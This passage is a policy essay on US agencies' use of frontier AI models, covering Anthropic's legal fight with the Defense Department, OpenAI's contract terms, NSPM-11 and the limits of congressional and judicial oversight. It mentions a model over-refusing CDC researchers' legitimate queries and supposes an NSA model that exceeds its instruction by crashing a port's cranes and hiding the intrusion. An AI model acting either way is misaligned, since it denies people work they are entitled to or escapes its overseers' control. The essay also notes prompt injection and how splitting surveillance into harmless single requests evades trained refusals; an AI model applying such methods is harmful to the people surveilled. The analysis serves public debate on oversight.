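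Both rulings remain in force. The California injunction blocks the designation under the other statute and the related orders by other agencies, but the department may still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and from contractors' work on them (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

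Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), calls rehearing requests typically a long shot, though the firm thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

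The courts disagree about how harshly the government may treat a supplier that insists on limits, but they do not dispute that it may refuse to buy from one. Even the California judge wrote that the department was free to choose its suppliers. A contractual limit therefore lasts only while an agency wants the model enough to accept those terms. The NSA, which kept using Anthropic's models during the dispute, was reportedly prepared to accept a ban on using them on Americans' data.

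### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement the day after Trump's order. It named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's exclusions, but OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI says that existing law, its own safeguards and the involvement of its staff will prevent the uses it opposes.

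*OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Fortune, 2026) reports one critic's view that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing the policies the contract cites. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, argued that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance" because Executive Order 12333 permits collection abroad that also picks up Americans' messages.

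On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on surveilling Americans, which addressed some of these concerns. The ban also covers data bought from brokers, and there it seems to go further than the law, because an agency may otherwise buy such data without a warrant. But the wording that The Decoder reproduces begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what those laws already forbid. Masnick's objection also still partly applies, because the ban covers only intentional surveillance. If an agency intercepts messages abroad and collects some of an American's among them, it can say that it did not intend to.

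The department has said that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement, but this assurance does not cover the CIA. It also concerns who uses the service, not who receives the results, and nothing OpenAI has published would stop another military office from running a query and passing the answer to the NSA. Outsiders have seen only the passages OpenAI chose to release, and The Intercept (2026) described the company's explanations that week as muddled. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the new wording but thought the world "should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

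Google and xAI have not published comparable clauses, and neither has released a term that excludes intelligence agencies or gives them special conditions. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the two companies' promises with OpenAI's. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so both companies' agreements with the department very probably permit any lawful use.

### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

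In June the president extended much of the department's position to all national security agencies. NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), directs them to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on. They must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether government approval would allow a company to disable a system or only to modify it.

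The rule makes sense for some dangers, such as a supplier replacing a model with one that behaves differently while soldiers are using it to plan a rescue. But it doesn't suit hosted services well. OpenAI could presumably use the filters on its service for the department to block a request. A contract can forbid this during a mission, but OpenAI would still be able to do it. If agencies read the rule strictly, they will prefer copies that they run themselves, where the developer can see the least of what they do.

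NSPM-11 does not explicitly prohibit usage policies, and a written ban on mass surveillance does not by itself disable anything. But an agency might argue that a supplier that threatens to end a contract over a breach is trying to prevent the system's use. Refusals that the developer trains into a model are harder to classify. They prevent some uses, but if the government knew of them when it accepted the model, the developer has not secretly modified anything. The D.C. Circuit's ruling, though it concerns a different law, helps an agency that wants to treat these refusals as a risk.

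As far as the law allows, senior officials must order the end of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. The text does not define a pattern, but one failed negotiation would probably not be enough. In principle, a company that repeatedly helped with unlawful surveillance could also lose its contracts, because the policies ban that too.

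Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing information about threats. They must report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or the public. It also does not specify whether agency heads can renew an exception. An agency could therefore keep using a supplier that the government publicly condemns, on terms that only a few officials know.

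### What a developer can see and stop

A developer's ability to enforce its terms depends more on where the model runs than on how firmly it has worded them.

| Deployment | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service that the developer runs | Requests and answers, if the contract lets it or its cleared staff look | It can block requests, change the filters or close the account |
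| Copy in a government or partner's cloud | The contract and perhaps the amount of use, but usually not the requests | It can withhold the next version or end the contract, but the current model keeps working |
| Copy on the agency's isolated network | Whatever the agency chooses to report | It can withhold the next version; trained refusals remain until the agency removes them |

Claude Gov shows how little the developer may control in the second arrangement. Monitoring on commercial Claude can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a limited monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The district court found that the company was "incapable of enforcing" its usage policy by technical means and could not view the department's prompts. Anthropic also could not alter a model already in use. It would have to train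 a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies would test before accepting.

The developer can put pressure on an agency by withholding the next version, because models go out of date within months. But this works slowly, and the developer must first learn that the agency has broken the terms.

Even a developer that hosts the model and can read an agency's requests may not know what they are for. Suppose an analyst sends OpenAI's system 500 telephone numbers and asks which of their owners met in the past week. The numbers could belong to a smuggling ring abroad or to the organisers of a protest in Ohio. An engineer with a security clearance who reads the request may not know which, or whether a court has approved the search. The engineer would have to ask the analyst's agency, which might refuse to answer. The hosting company can, however, see how many requests the agency sends.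 Ten million such requests in a week would be enough to suggest something other than an ordinary investigation.

### Refusals inside the model

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it a tendency rather than an exact rule, so it sometimes refuses legitimate work and sometimes helps with a harmful request worded innocently. The CDC's researchers, for example, had a proper reason to ask about dangerous diseases, but the commercial model could not distinguish them from members of the public and refused some of their prompts.

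Government versions such as Claude Gov reduce these errors by refusing less. But a developer that relaxes the training for legitimate intelligence work may also weaken refusals that could have stopped an abuse. No developer, including Anthropic, has published test results comparing refusals by its government and commercial models, so it is hard to judge how far this has happened.

Refusals would be a poor defence against mass surveillance. A model that handles one request at a time might refuse to "monitor every critic of the president", but it would probably not refuse to summarise a single letter. An agency could send it a million letters one by one and collect the summaries in a database. To detect the surveillance, the model would need a record of the agency's earlier requests and of what the agency did with the answers, which agencies have good security reasons not to allow.

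The D.C. Circuit majority treated Claude's trained refusals as a way for Anthropic to control what the military could do, but the refusals give the company very little control over surveillance. They are more likely to stop a legitimate task at a bad moment, which was the department's stated fear.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's action against Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, is a rare public case of a technology company enforcing its terms against an intelligence agency. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, ordered a review with outside lawyers. The review found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, and on 25 September Microsoft's president,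 Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Microsoft could act because the recordings were on its own machines. It did not need to examine them, since the reviewers relied on the company's business records and internal messages. But it acted only after journalists discovered the misuse. In May 2025, Microsoft had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the newspaper's August article, so Microsoft's decision made the surveillance less convenient but probably did not end it.

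The case is somewhat encouraging because Microsoft enforced its terms against a powerful customer. But a foreign ministry has much less power over Microsoft than the US government has over an American developer. Microsoft could also switch off the cloud services because it hosted them, but it could not have disabled a copy of a model on the unit's own network.

### The case for developers' limits

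Governments have always needed many people to spy on a whole population. Some of those people refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, and objections from officials and managers limited both Stellar Wind and SHAMROCK. If software read the messages and wrote the reports, an agency would need far fewer people who could object, and the software might never refuse.

A secret programme is more likely to be exposed if it needs more people. Suppose it needs 2,000 analysts, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If a model replaces the analysts and the programme needs only 12 engineers, the chance falls to about 1%. Real people don't act independently, because they share training and loyalties, and an agency can divide the work so that few of them understand it. SHAMROCK lasted thirty years,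 which suggests that refusal was never a reliable protection. But it sometimes worked, and a model could remove most of the protection it gave.

A developer's limits might replace part of the check that agency employees provide when they can refuse to take part. Developers have employees with consciences too, and some who worked at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But a developer's employees can withhold their cooperation only while the agency needs it. This argument supports hosted services and cleared staff more strongly than it supports a contract clause for a model the agency runs alone.

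A second argument is that officials can interpret the word "lawful" in secret, as they did with "relevant" in the telephone records programme. A developer that accepts all lawful purposes therefore accepts whatever reading of the law the agency's lawyers adopt, including one it may never see. A separate ban on mass surveillance would apply however the lawyers read the law, but if the contract does not define "mass", officials could search 5,000 people's messages and maintain that the operation was targeted.

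### The case against a company's veto

The main objection to developers setting such limits is that voters can't remove an executive like Dario Amodei as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the president, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that decisions about war must remain with officials accountable to the president and the people, according to *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It added that a supplier's power to withhold or change vital technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

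The objection is strong against an arrangement in which officials must call a company for permission during an operation. A company executive would know less than the commander, would not be accountable for the result and might be unreachable. The objection is much weaker against an exclusion that both sides agree to in advance. A landlord who leases a warehouse to the army may forbid it to store explosives there without gaining any command over the army, which can rent another warehouse for them.

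That reply assumes the agency can turn to another developer. Few companies make frontier models, and by May 2026 the shortage of new chips on classified networks had left the NSA with few alternatives to Anthropic. If every leading developer adopted the same exclusion, a handful of executives would in effect have made national policy. The best answer to this objection is that Congress could settle the matter, either by writing the exclusion into law or by allowing agencies to override it. Until Congress does, any limit beyond existing law has to come from a company.

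People could die if a model refuses a lawful request during a rescue or a missile attack, and no one can promise that a model will never do so. But an agency can reduce the danger by testing the model on realistic tasks beforehand and keeping a second supplier ready. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company if it could not accept his terms. Agencies that depend on one supplier can also lose access for other reasons. Parts of the NSA suddenly lost Mythos 5 in June because of a government order, not a dispute over Anthropic's limits.

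A company with the power to refuse an agency could misuse that power. A future chief executive might withhold a model to help a foreign business partner or to embarrass a president he disliked. He might also quietly drop a limit to win a contract. A written exclusion that applies equally to every administration offers some protection against favouritism, but the company could still agree to remove it.

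## Who oversees secret access, and what can they see?

A developer often cannot see what an agency does with its model, so legislators, judges and officials with security clearances do most of the checking. An agency can adopt a new model without approval from a judge or legislator. The main US overseers differ in what they hear about, what they can demand and whether they can stop an activity.

| Overseer | What it hears without asking | What it can demand | Can it stop a use? | Condition in December 2026 |
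|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Significant activities, plans and failures | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if the majority agrees | Only by changing the law or the budget | Democrats take control of both chambers in January |
| Inspectors general | Complaints from staff | Nearly all of their agency's records | No | Less secure since the dismissals of January 2025 |
| Agency lawyers | Whatever staff bring to them | Their agency's files | Often in practice, but the agency's head can overrule them | The NSA's top lawyer lost her post in 2025 |
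| FISA Court | The facts behind each application, and breaches of its rules | More facts before it approves | Yes, if the surveillance needs its approval | Working, mostly in secret |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reports from agencies' privacy officers | Records of counterterrorism programmes | No | One member out of five |
| Government Accountability Office | Very little about intelligence | Most federal records, but few on core intelligence work | No | An acting head and a disputed nominee |

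### The intelligence committees

The House and the Senate each have an intelligence committee with cleared staff. Under the National Security Act, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Agencies must also report serious failures and supply the material that either committee requests. However, the agencies' duty is subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and administrations have sometimes treated this as permission to withhold details.

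It is unclear when adopting a model counts as a significant activity. Adopting a chatbot to draft emails surely doesn't, but giving Mythos to the NSA's hackers probably does. The agency judges this first, and a committee can't easily challenge an omission it doesn't know about.

The committees cannot veto an operation, but they help decide how much an agency may spend. The amounts are in a classified schedule that has the legal status of public law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Any senator may read the classified annex that contains it, subject to the committee's rules. Congress can therefore set legally binding limits on spending on AI models without making them public.

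### Inspectors general and agency lawyers

Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and illegality inside their agencies. They are better placed than any other overseer to see how analysts use a model, because they can examine the logs and interview the analysts. The agency's head, or in some cases the Secretary of Defense, can block an inquiry to protect vital national security interests but must explain the decision to Congress.

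In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Department of Defense, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. Inspectors general now have reason to fear being fired over an unwelcome report. The House's intelligence bill for 2027 would give the inspector general for the whole intelligence community extra law enforcement powers against fraud and mismanagement (ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). Those powers would help catch an official who steals from a secret budget, but they wouldn't help explain why a model missed a message.

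An agency's lawyers usually see a proposal before anyone outside the agency does, and many programmes can't start without their approval. Yet they may struggle to judge a model's legality because they will have difficulty tracing the data that trained it, especially if a contractor did the training, according to Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks. The lawyers also answer to the officials they advise. In July 2025 the Department of Defense removed the NSA's general counsel, April Doss, after the activist Laura Loomer campaigned against her, according to press reports at the time.

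### The FISA Court

The FISA Court can refuse permission, and it can make an agency rebuild its tools, as it reportedly did in a secret March 2026 ruling on search filters. But it does not review most collection under Executive Order 12333, including the NSA's hacking of foreign networks.

The court normally hears only from the government. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must usually appoint an outside adviser, who may be a lawyer or a technical expert. The adviser could ask how a model selects which messages an analyst sees, but only if someone has told the court that a model is being used.

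Deeks expects the court to demand details of an AI system's training data, parameters and error rates when the government seeks an order to monitor a particular person. Patel doubts it would, but notes that Congress could require the government to provide them. She also wants the court to examine AI in its yearly review of Section 702, under which the government targeted nearly 300,000 people in 2024. The yearly review seems the more useful place to examine AI, because a model has far more material to sort under Section 702 than in one person's wiretap.

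### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which found little benefit in the telephone records programme, can read classified files and publish what it learns. It needs three members for a quorum but has had only one, the Republican Beth Williams, since Trump pushed out its three Democrats in early 2025. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board cannot conduct business as a board without a quorum.

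The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) still publish reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In their April 2026 report on Section 702, they warned that agents who search too little for Americans' messages could miss threats. Critics called the report the work of one member who favours the agencies, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). But in a later report, listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, the staff concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to direct the bureau's resources. The board is still of some use, but with only one member it lacks the internal disagreement that gave its earlier findings weight.

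Two of the dismissed members sued, and in May 2025 a judge ruled their removal illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit then put the ruling on hold, reasoning that only an explicit law can protect such officials from dismissal and that the board's statute has no such clause (Bloomberg Law, *Trump’s Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*). In November 2026 the members' lawyer told the appeals court that Congress had shown its intent to protect them from dismissal by moving the board out of the president's executive office (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). If both returned, the board would have its quorum, unless their terms had expired by then.

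Even with all its seats filled, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board might have little authority to review the NSA's use of Mythos. The board's statute concerns programmes against terrorism (PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*), whereas the NSA is reportedly using the model to study networks in countries such as China and Russia.

### The congressional auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It has nearly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, and it has the technical staff that the intelligence committees lack. But intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence tells them to cooperate in general, but usually to withhold information about core work,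 including collection operations and analytical techniques. If an agency used a model to sort intercepts, it could easily call the model an analytical technique and withhold information about it.

GAO has had an acting head since 30 December 2025. The president's nominee for the 15-year post, Eric Ueland, is a senior official at the White House budget office. A Democratic senator accused that office of refusing to cooperate with GAO's audits (FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*). A Senate committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, although the commission that is supposed by law to propose candidates had never met (FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). Ueland promised to be nonpartisan, but if the full Senate confirms him, fewer Democrats would be persuaded by a GAO audit that cleared an agency's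 use of AI.

### Is hacking with a model covert action?

US law has stricter rules for covert action than for ordinary intelligence work. Covert action means activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve it in a written "finding" that it supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. A finding cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or any statute.

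The president normally tells both intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but they cannot veto it. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight members of Congress, the "Gang of Eight", but he must give his reasons. The eight are the party leaders in each chamber and the top Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee.

The legal definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities and activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. In 2018 Congress specified that secret military operations in cyberspace generally count as traditional military activities. The Department of Defense must tell the armed services committees about the more sensitive ones within 48 hours afterwards.

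Suppose a model finds a flaw that gives access to a foreign port's computers. If the NSA uses it to copy the port's emails, that is ordinary intelligence collection and requires no presidential finding. If the CIA uses it to stop the port's cranes and hides its role, that is covert action, and the president must sign a finding. If Cyber Command stops the cranes, that is probably a military operation, and a different set of congressional committees hears about it later. One general heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, so he could be responsible for both copying the emails and stopping the cranes.

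The rule therefore depends on who is hacking and why, whether or not they use a model. This may become awkward as agencies give models more independence. If the NSA told a model only to copy emails, and it crashed the cranes while hiding the intrusion, the crash would not be covert action because nobody would have intended to influence anything. The NSA would presumably still have to report it as a significant intelligence failure.

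A presidential finding also doesn't guarantee that the president considers each operation. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that a 2018 finding let the CIA carry out cyber operations against several countries without seeking White House approval for each one. A model that can attack many networks in a day would let an agency do much more under such a general permission.

Presidents have also used restricted notice outside covert action. The Bush administration told only a few congressional leaders about Stellar Wind, although it was a collection programme rather than covert action. In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, concluded that this appeared inconsistent with the law. One of those leaders, Senator Jay Rockefeller, had written to the vice president in July 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult anyone who was. A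 senator told about a frontier model under the same restrictions would need technical advice even more.

Deeks suggests that Congress use the covert action law as a model for regulating high-risk AI in national security. Patel objects that such laws assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. This is a serious problem for overseeing a tool that sorts intercepts, because no single decision it makes is worth reporting, but it matters less for hacking, where an agency still chooses its targets.

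### The double black box

Deeks uses the term "double black box" for two kinds of concealment that reinforce each other. Secrecy hides a national security programme from outsiders, and the opacity of AI hides how a model reaches its results, even from the officials who use it. She argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that overseers will find it harder to tell whether an AI tool complies with the law, whether its advice is good and who is to blame for its mistakes. She worries that even honest, competent officials who work in secret become careless and think alike, with nobody who holds a different view there to correct them.

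To see how much each kind of concealment matters, suppose an agency asks a model whether the owner of a foreign warehouse is supplying missile parts. The model searches 3,000 intercepted messages, selects 60 of them and writes a two-page assessment, which concludes with high confidence that the owner is supplying the parts. Officials approve an attack on the warehouse. A year later, an inspector general wants to know whether the assessment was sound.

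She cannot learn this from the two pages. She needs the analyst's instructions and every draft, because the analyst may have asked five times and kept the most alarming answer. She also needs the 60 messages, the 2,940 that the model passed over, and the model's exact version and settings. Results from older cases in which the truth later came out would show how often the model is wrong when it reports high confidence. She also needs to know what people changed in the assessment before they approved it.

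She can use these records to run the model again. If it accuses the owner in only 11 of 20 attempts, the claim of high confidence was unjustified, whatever happened inside the model. She can also remove one message and see whether the conclusion changes. No one can do this with a human analyst, who cannot forget a message and start again. However, an analyst can answer questions under oath about their reasoning, while a model's later explanation may be plausible but unrelated to how it reached its answer.

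The model's opacity is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems, as long as the agency has kept ordinary records and still has the same version of the model. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the National Archives has advised agencies on keeping AI inputs and outputs as records. But on a hosted service, the developer may have retired that version before anyone asks about it.

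Few people could read the whole file. The inspector general could read everything the agency holds, though perhaps not the tests the developer ran. A committee's staff could ask for the messages, but the agency would probably offer a summary instead to protect its sources. The agency would probably refuse GAO's request. The FISA Court might have approved the collection of some messages, but it doesn't judge what analysts conclude from them. The agency's lawyers could have looked before the attack, when it mattered most, but may have seen only the two pages. If the military destroyed the warehouse, the armed services committees would examine the attack, while the intelligence committees would oversee the agency that wrote the assessment.

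### What overseers have done about AI

Congress became much more active in 2026, but mostly not on how agencies use the models. In April OpenAI and Anthropic held separate classified briefings for House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new models' hacking abilities (Anews, *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models*, 2026). At a hearing on 4 June, the chairman of the committee's cybersecurity panel promised to watch how CISA turned early access to models into practical help for critical infrastructure (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). He made no similar promise about the NSA, which his panel does not oversee. In July the House Intelligence Committee heard from former officials about foreign spies who target AI companies (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*,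 2026).

The annual intelligence bills address the matter more directly. The Senate committee passed its version in May by 14 votes to 3. That bill includes measures to make agencies' use of AI more transparent, including in decisions that could kill people, according to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly. The House committee passed its own bill behind closed doors in July. ExecutiveGov reports that it would significantly increase spending on frontier models for collection and cyber operations, create a chief AI officer for all the agencies and forbid them to hide financial information from the committees. Congress may need that last rule to track the billions the agencies want for computing, but the bill would also expand the activity that the committee has to oversee.

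Legislators have complained about how little they hear. On 4 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wrote to the administration about its "opaque" handling of frontier models. They said it had to keep Congress "fully apprised" when it used powers Congress had delegated. In the letter, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), they asked nine questions and set a 30-day deadline. They asked which agencies, including the NSA, decide whether a model is too dangerous, and how officials record the changes they ask developers to make, including informal requests. The senators wanted an unclassified reply, so Warner may already have known some of the answers and wanted the public to have them too.

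Wilkinson reports that in October the top Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on AI in military operations, including contracts with suppliers and rules for keeping records. As members of the minority they could not compel one, but from January Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. However, the investigations and new rules that Democrats promised at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December were for the companies whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The witnesses disagreed about whether existing law was enough. There appears to be no published audit of how any US intelligence agency uses a frontier model.

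### Can the public rely on secret briefings?

The committees' defenders can fairly say that public silence proves little about their oversight. Members and cleared staff see documents that no journalist does, and House committee chairman Rick Crawford says the secrecy of the work gives the committee a "heightened responsibility" for rigorous oversight (House Intelligence Committee (2026)). Committees have also forced changes. The Senate committee spent years reviewing millions of pages of CIA documents on its secret interrogation programme. After the committee published a summary in 2014, Congress banned the harshest methods.

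Laws that expire give Congress another means of pressure. Democrats let Section 702 lapse over Pulte's appointment, and the same week Trump nominated Jay Clayton, whom top Democrats on the intelligence committees considered more qualified (McDaniel, 2026, *Trump nominates Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*). No comparable law on agencies' use of AI models comes up for renewal, so members have no such deadline to use as leverage.

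The same successes show the weakness of secret oversight. The CIA's interrogation programme began in 2002, but the full Senate committee first heard about it in September 2006. In 2003 Congress stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search vast collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. National Journal reported in 2006 that parts of it had continued under new names at a research office housed at the NSA, with money from a classified budget. Congress had allowed some of this work to continue for use against foreigners, but the public could not see how much of the project survived.

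An oral briefing is also a poor way to explain a technical subject. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced how Warner's account of what the NSA's director had told him about Mythos spread online. Officials disputed that account. Whichever version was right, the committee's vice chairman and the agency he oversees disagreed about the result of one test.

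Members of Congress also have little reason to look for faults, since, as Patel notes, both parties agree that AI is essential to competing with China. Defense One reported that Representative Himes, who wants the NSA to have the best hacking tools, also said the government should be "cultivating" its relationship with Anthropic. His position is reasonable, but when a committee's leaders in both parties want more access, somebody else needs to ask what could go wrong. In The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, a former official who helped write the 2004 intelligence reform law calls Congress "AWOL". He mainly wants Congress to restore the agencies' tools, so not all critics of weak oversight want stricter limits.

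A well-informed committee member who objects may be unable to warn the public. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew about the telephone records programme from secret briefings and had sent Clapper the question a day in advance, but he could not correct the answer without revealing classified information. The public learned that it was false three months later, when Snowden's documents appeared.

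## What may stay secret, and what should be disclosed?

Senator Wyden could have corrected Clapper in 2013 without exposing any suspect or wiretap. The secret he had to keep was mainly a legal interpretation. A court had read the word "relevant" broadly enough to cover records of nearly every American's phone calls. An agency's use of AI involves several kinds of secrets, and some are much easier to justify keeping than others.

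### Five layers

Targets and methods need the most protection. A foreign official who learns that the NSA is reading his messages will stop sending them, and the agency may never regain the source. But the same secrecy gives people wrongly singled out by a model almost no way to object. Just Security made this point about surveillance and vetting systems while the Biden administration was preparing its AI memorandum. Overseers with security clearances therefore have to look for such mistakes.

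Individual operations are nearly as sensitive while they are under way, but the reason for secrecy weakens over time. Once a break-in is over and the target has replaced its computers, the main thing left to hide may be a mistake by the agency. Secrecy can also prevent the developer from learning about a fault in the model that it could fix. If a model invents a source in an assessment, the agency could describe the error to the developer without revealing who the assessment was about.

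Agencies have a good reason to hide the exact model and version they use. A foreign agency that knew which model sorted its intercepted messages could rent the same model and reword its messages until the model marked them as unimportant. It could also plant instructions in a document for the model to follow, an attack called prompt injection. But overseers need to know the version, because without it they can't repeat a result or tell whether published tests apply. The public could learn it a year or two after the agency retires the model, although a successor may share some of its weaknesses.

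The case for hiding the existence of an arrangement is weaker. So few companies make frontier models that a competent foreign service is presumably trying to infiltrate all of them already, so naming a supplier would probably help it little. The CIA has named companies it works with, and the Department of Defense has named eight that supply its classified networks. A company might want secrecy to avoid losing foreign customers, but those customers have a fair claim to know about the arrangement.

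Agencies have some reason to hide even their rules. A target who knows that analysts need extra approval to read Americans' messages may pose as an American. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that classifying the hacking benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But outsiders can't point out that a rule is unlawful or has a loophole if they can't read it.

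The following division seems reasonable.

| Layer | Public | Cleared overseers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets and methods | Not for decades | Yes, in the cases they examine | No, except what cleared staff need to see |
| Particular operations | Yearly totals, and serious failures after a delay | Yes | Faults in its model, without the target |
| Model and version | After a delay | Yes | Yes |
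| Existence of the arrangement | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Rules | Yes, without operational details | In full | In full where they concern its model |

### How officials keep access secret

Classification is the most familiar way to keep information secret. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, officials may classify information only if they can identify or describe the damage its release could do. They may not classify it to hide a crime or prevent embarrassment. The government must also own, produce or control the information. The NSA can therefore classify what it did with Mythos, but not what Anthropic independently discovered about the model.

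A law that classified private AI research would face a constitutional obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that it would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. The closest precedent for such a law is the Atomic Energy Act, which can make nuclear research secret even when it is done outside the government.

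Officials also classify too much. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg complained of "incorrect classifications" in a memo described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In an earlier notice, the Air Force had attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification to outdated software used by hundreds of classifying officials. Feinberg's remedy is a trial of AI-aided tools. These could become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, including those that determine what the public may learn about military AI.

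The government can also withhold a document without classifying it. It finished its framework for testing new models by August and left it unclassified, but an official said of unclassified material in general, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Hickok says people cannot use freedom of information requests to obtain the classified benchmark's criteria or results. She is probably right, but agencies must generally release final policies they apply, so someone who asked the Treasury or CISA for the framework would have a reasonable argument. The government could still claim another exemption, such as the one for companies' confidential information.

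The NSA has stronger legal grounds than most agencies for refusing requests about its suppliers. In 2010, after hackers attacked Google, the privacy group EPIC asked the NSA for its communications with the company. The agency admitted working "with a broad range of commercial partners", but would not confirm or deny any relationship with Google, according to the district court ruling in Justia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*. In May 2012 the D.C. Circuit upheld this answer, relying on a law that protects information about "any function" of the NSA, as EPIC explains. The judges accepted that admitting that any records existed might reveal whether the NSA had investigated the attack (Search Engine Watch's *Google NSA relationship secrecy continues despite courts efforts* (2012)).

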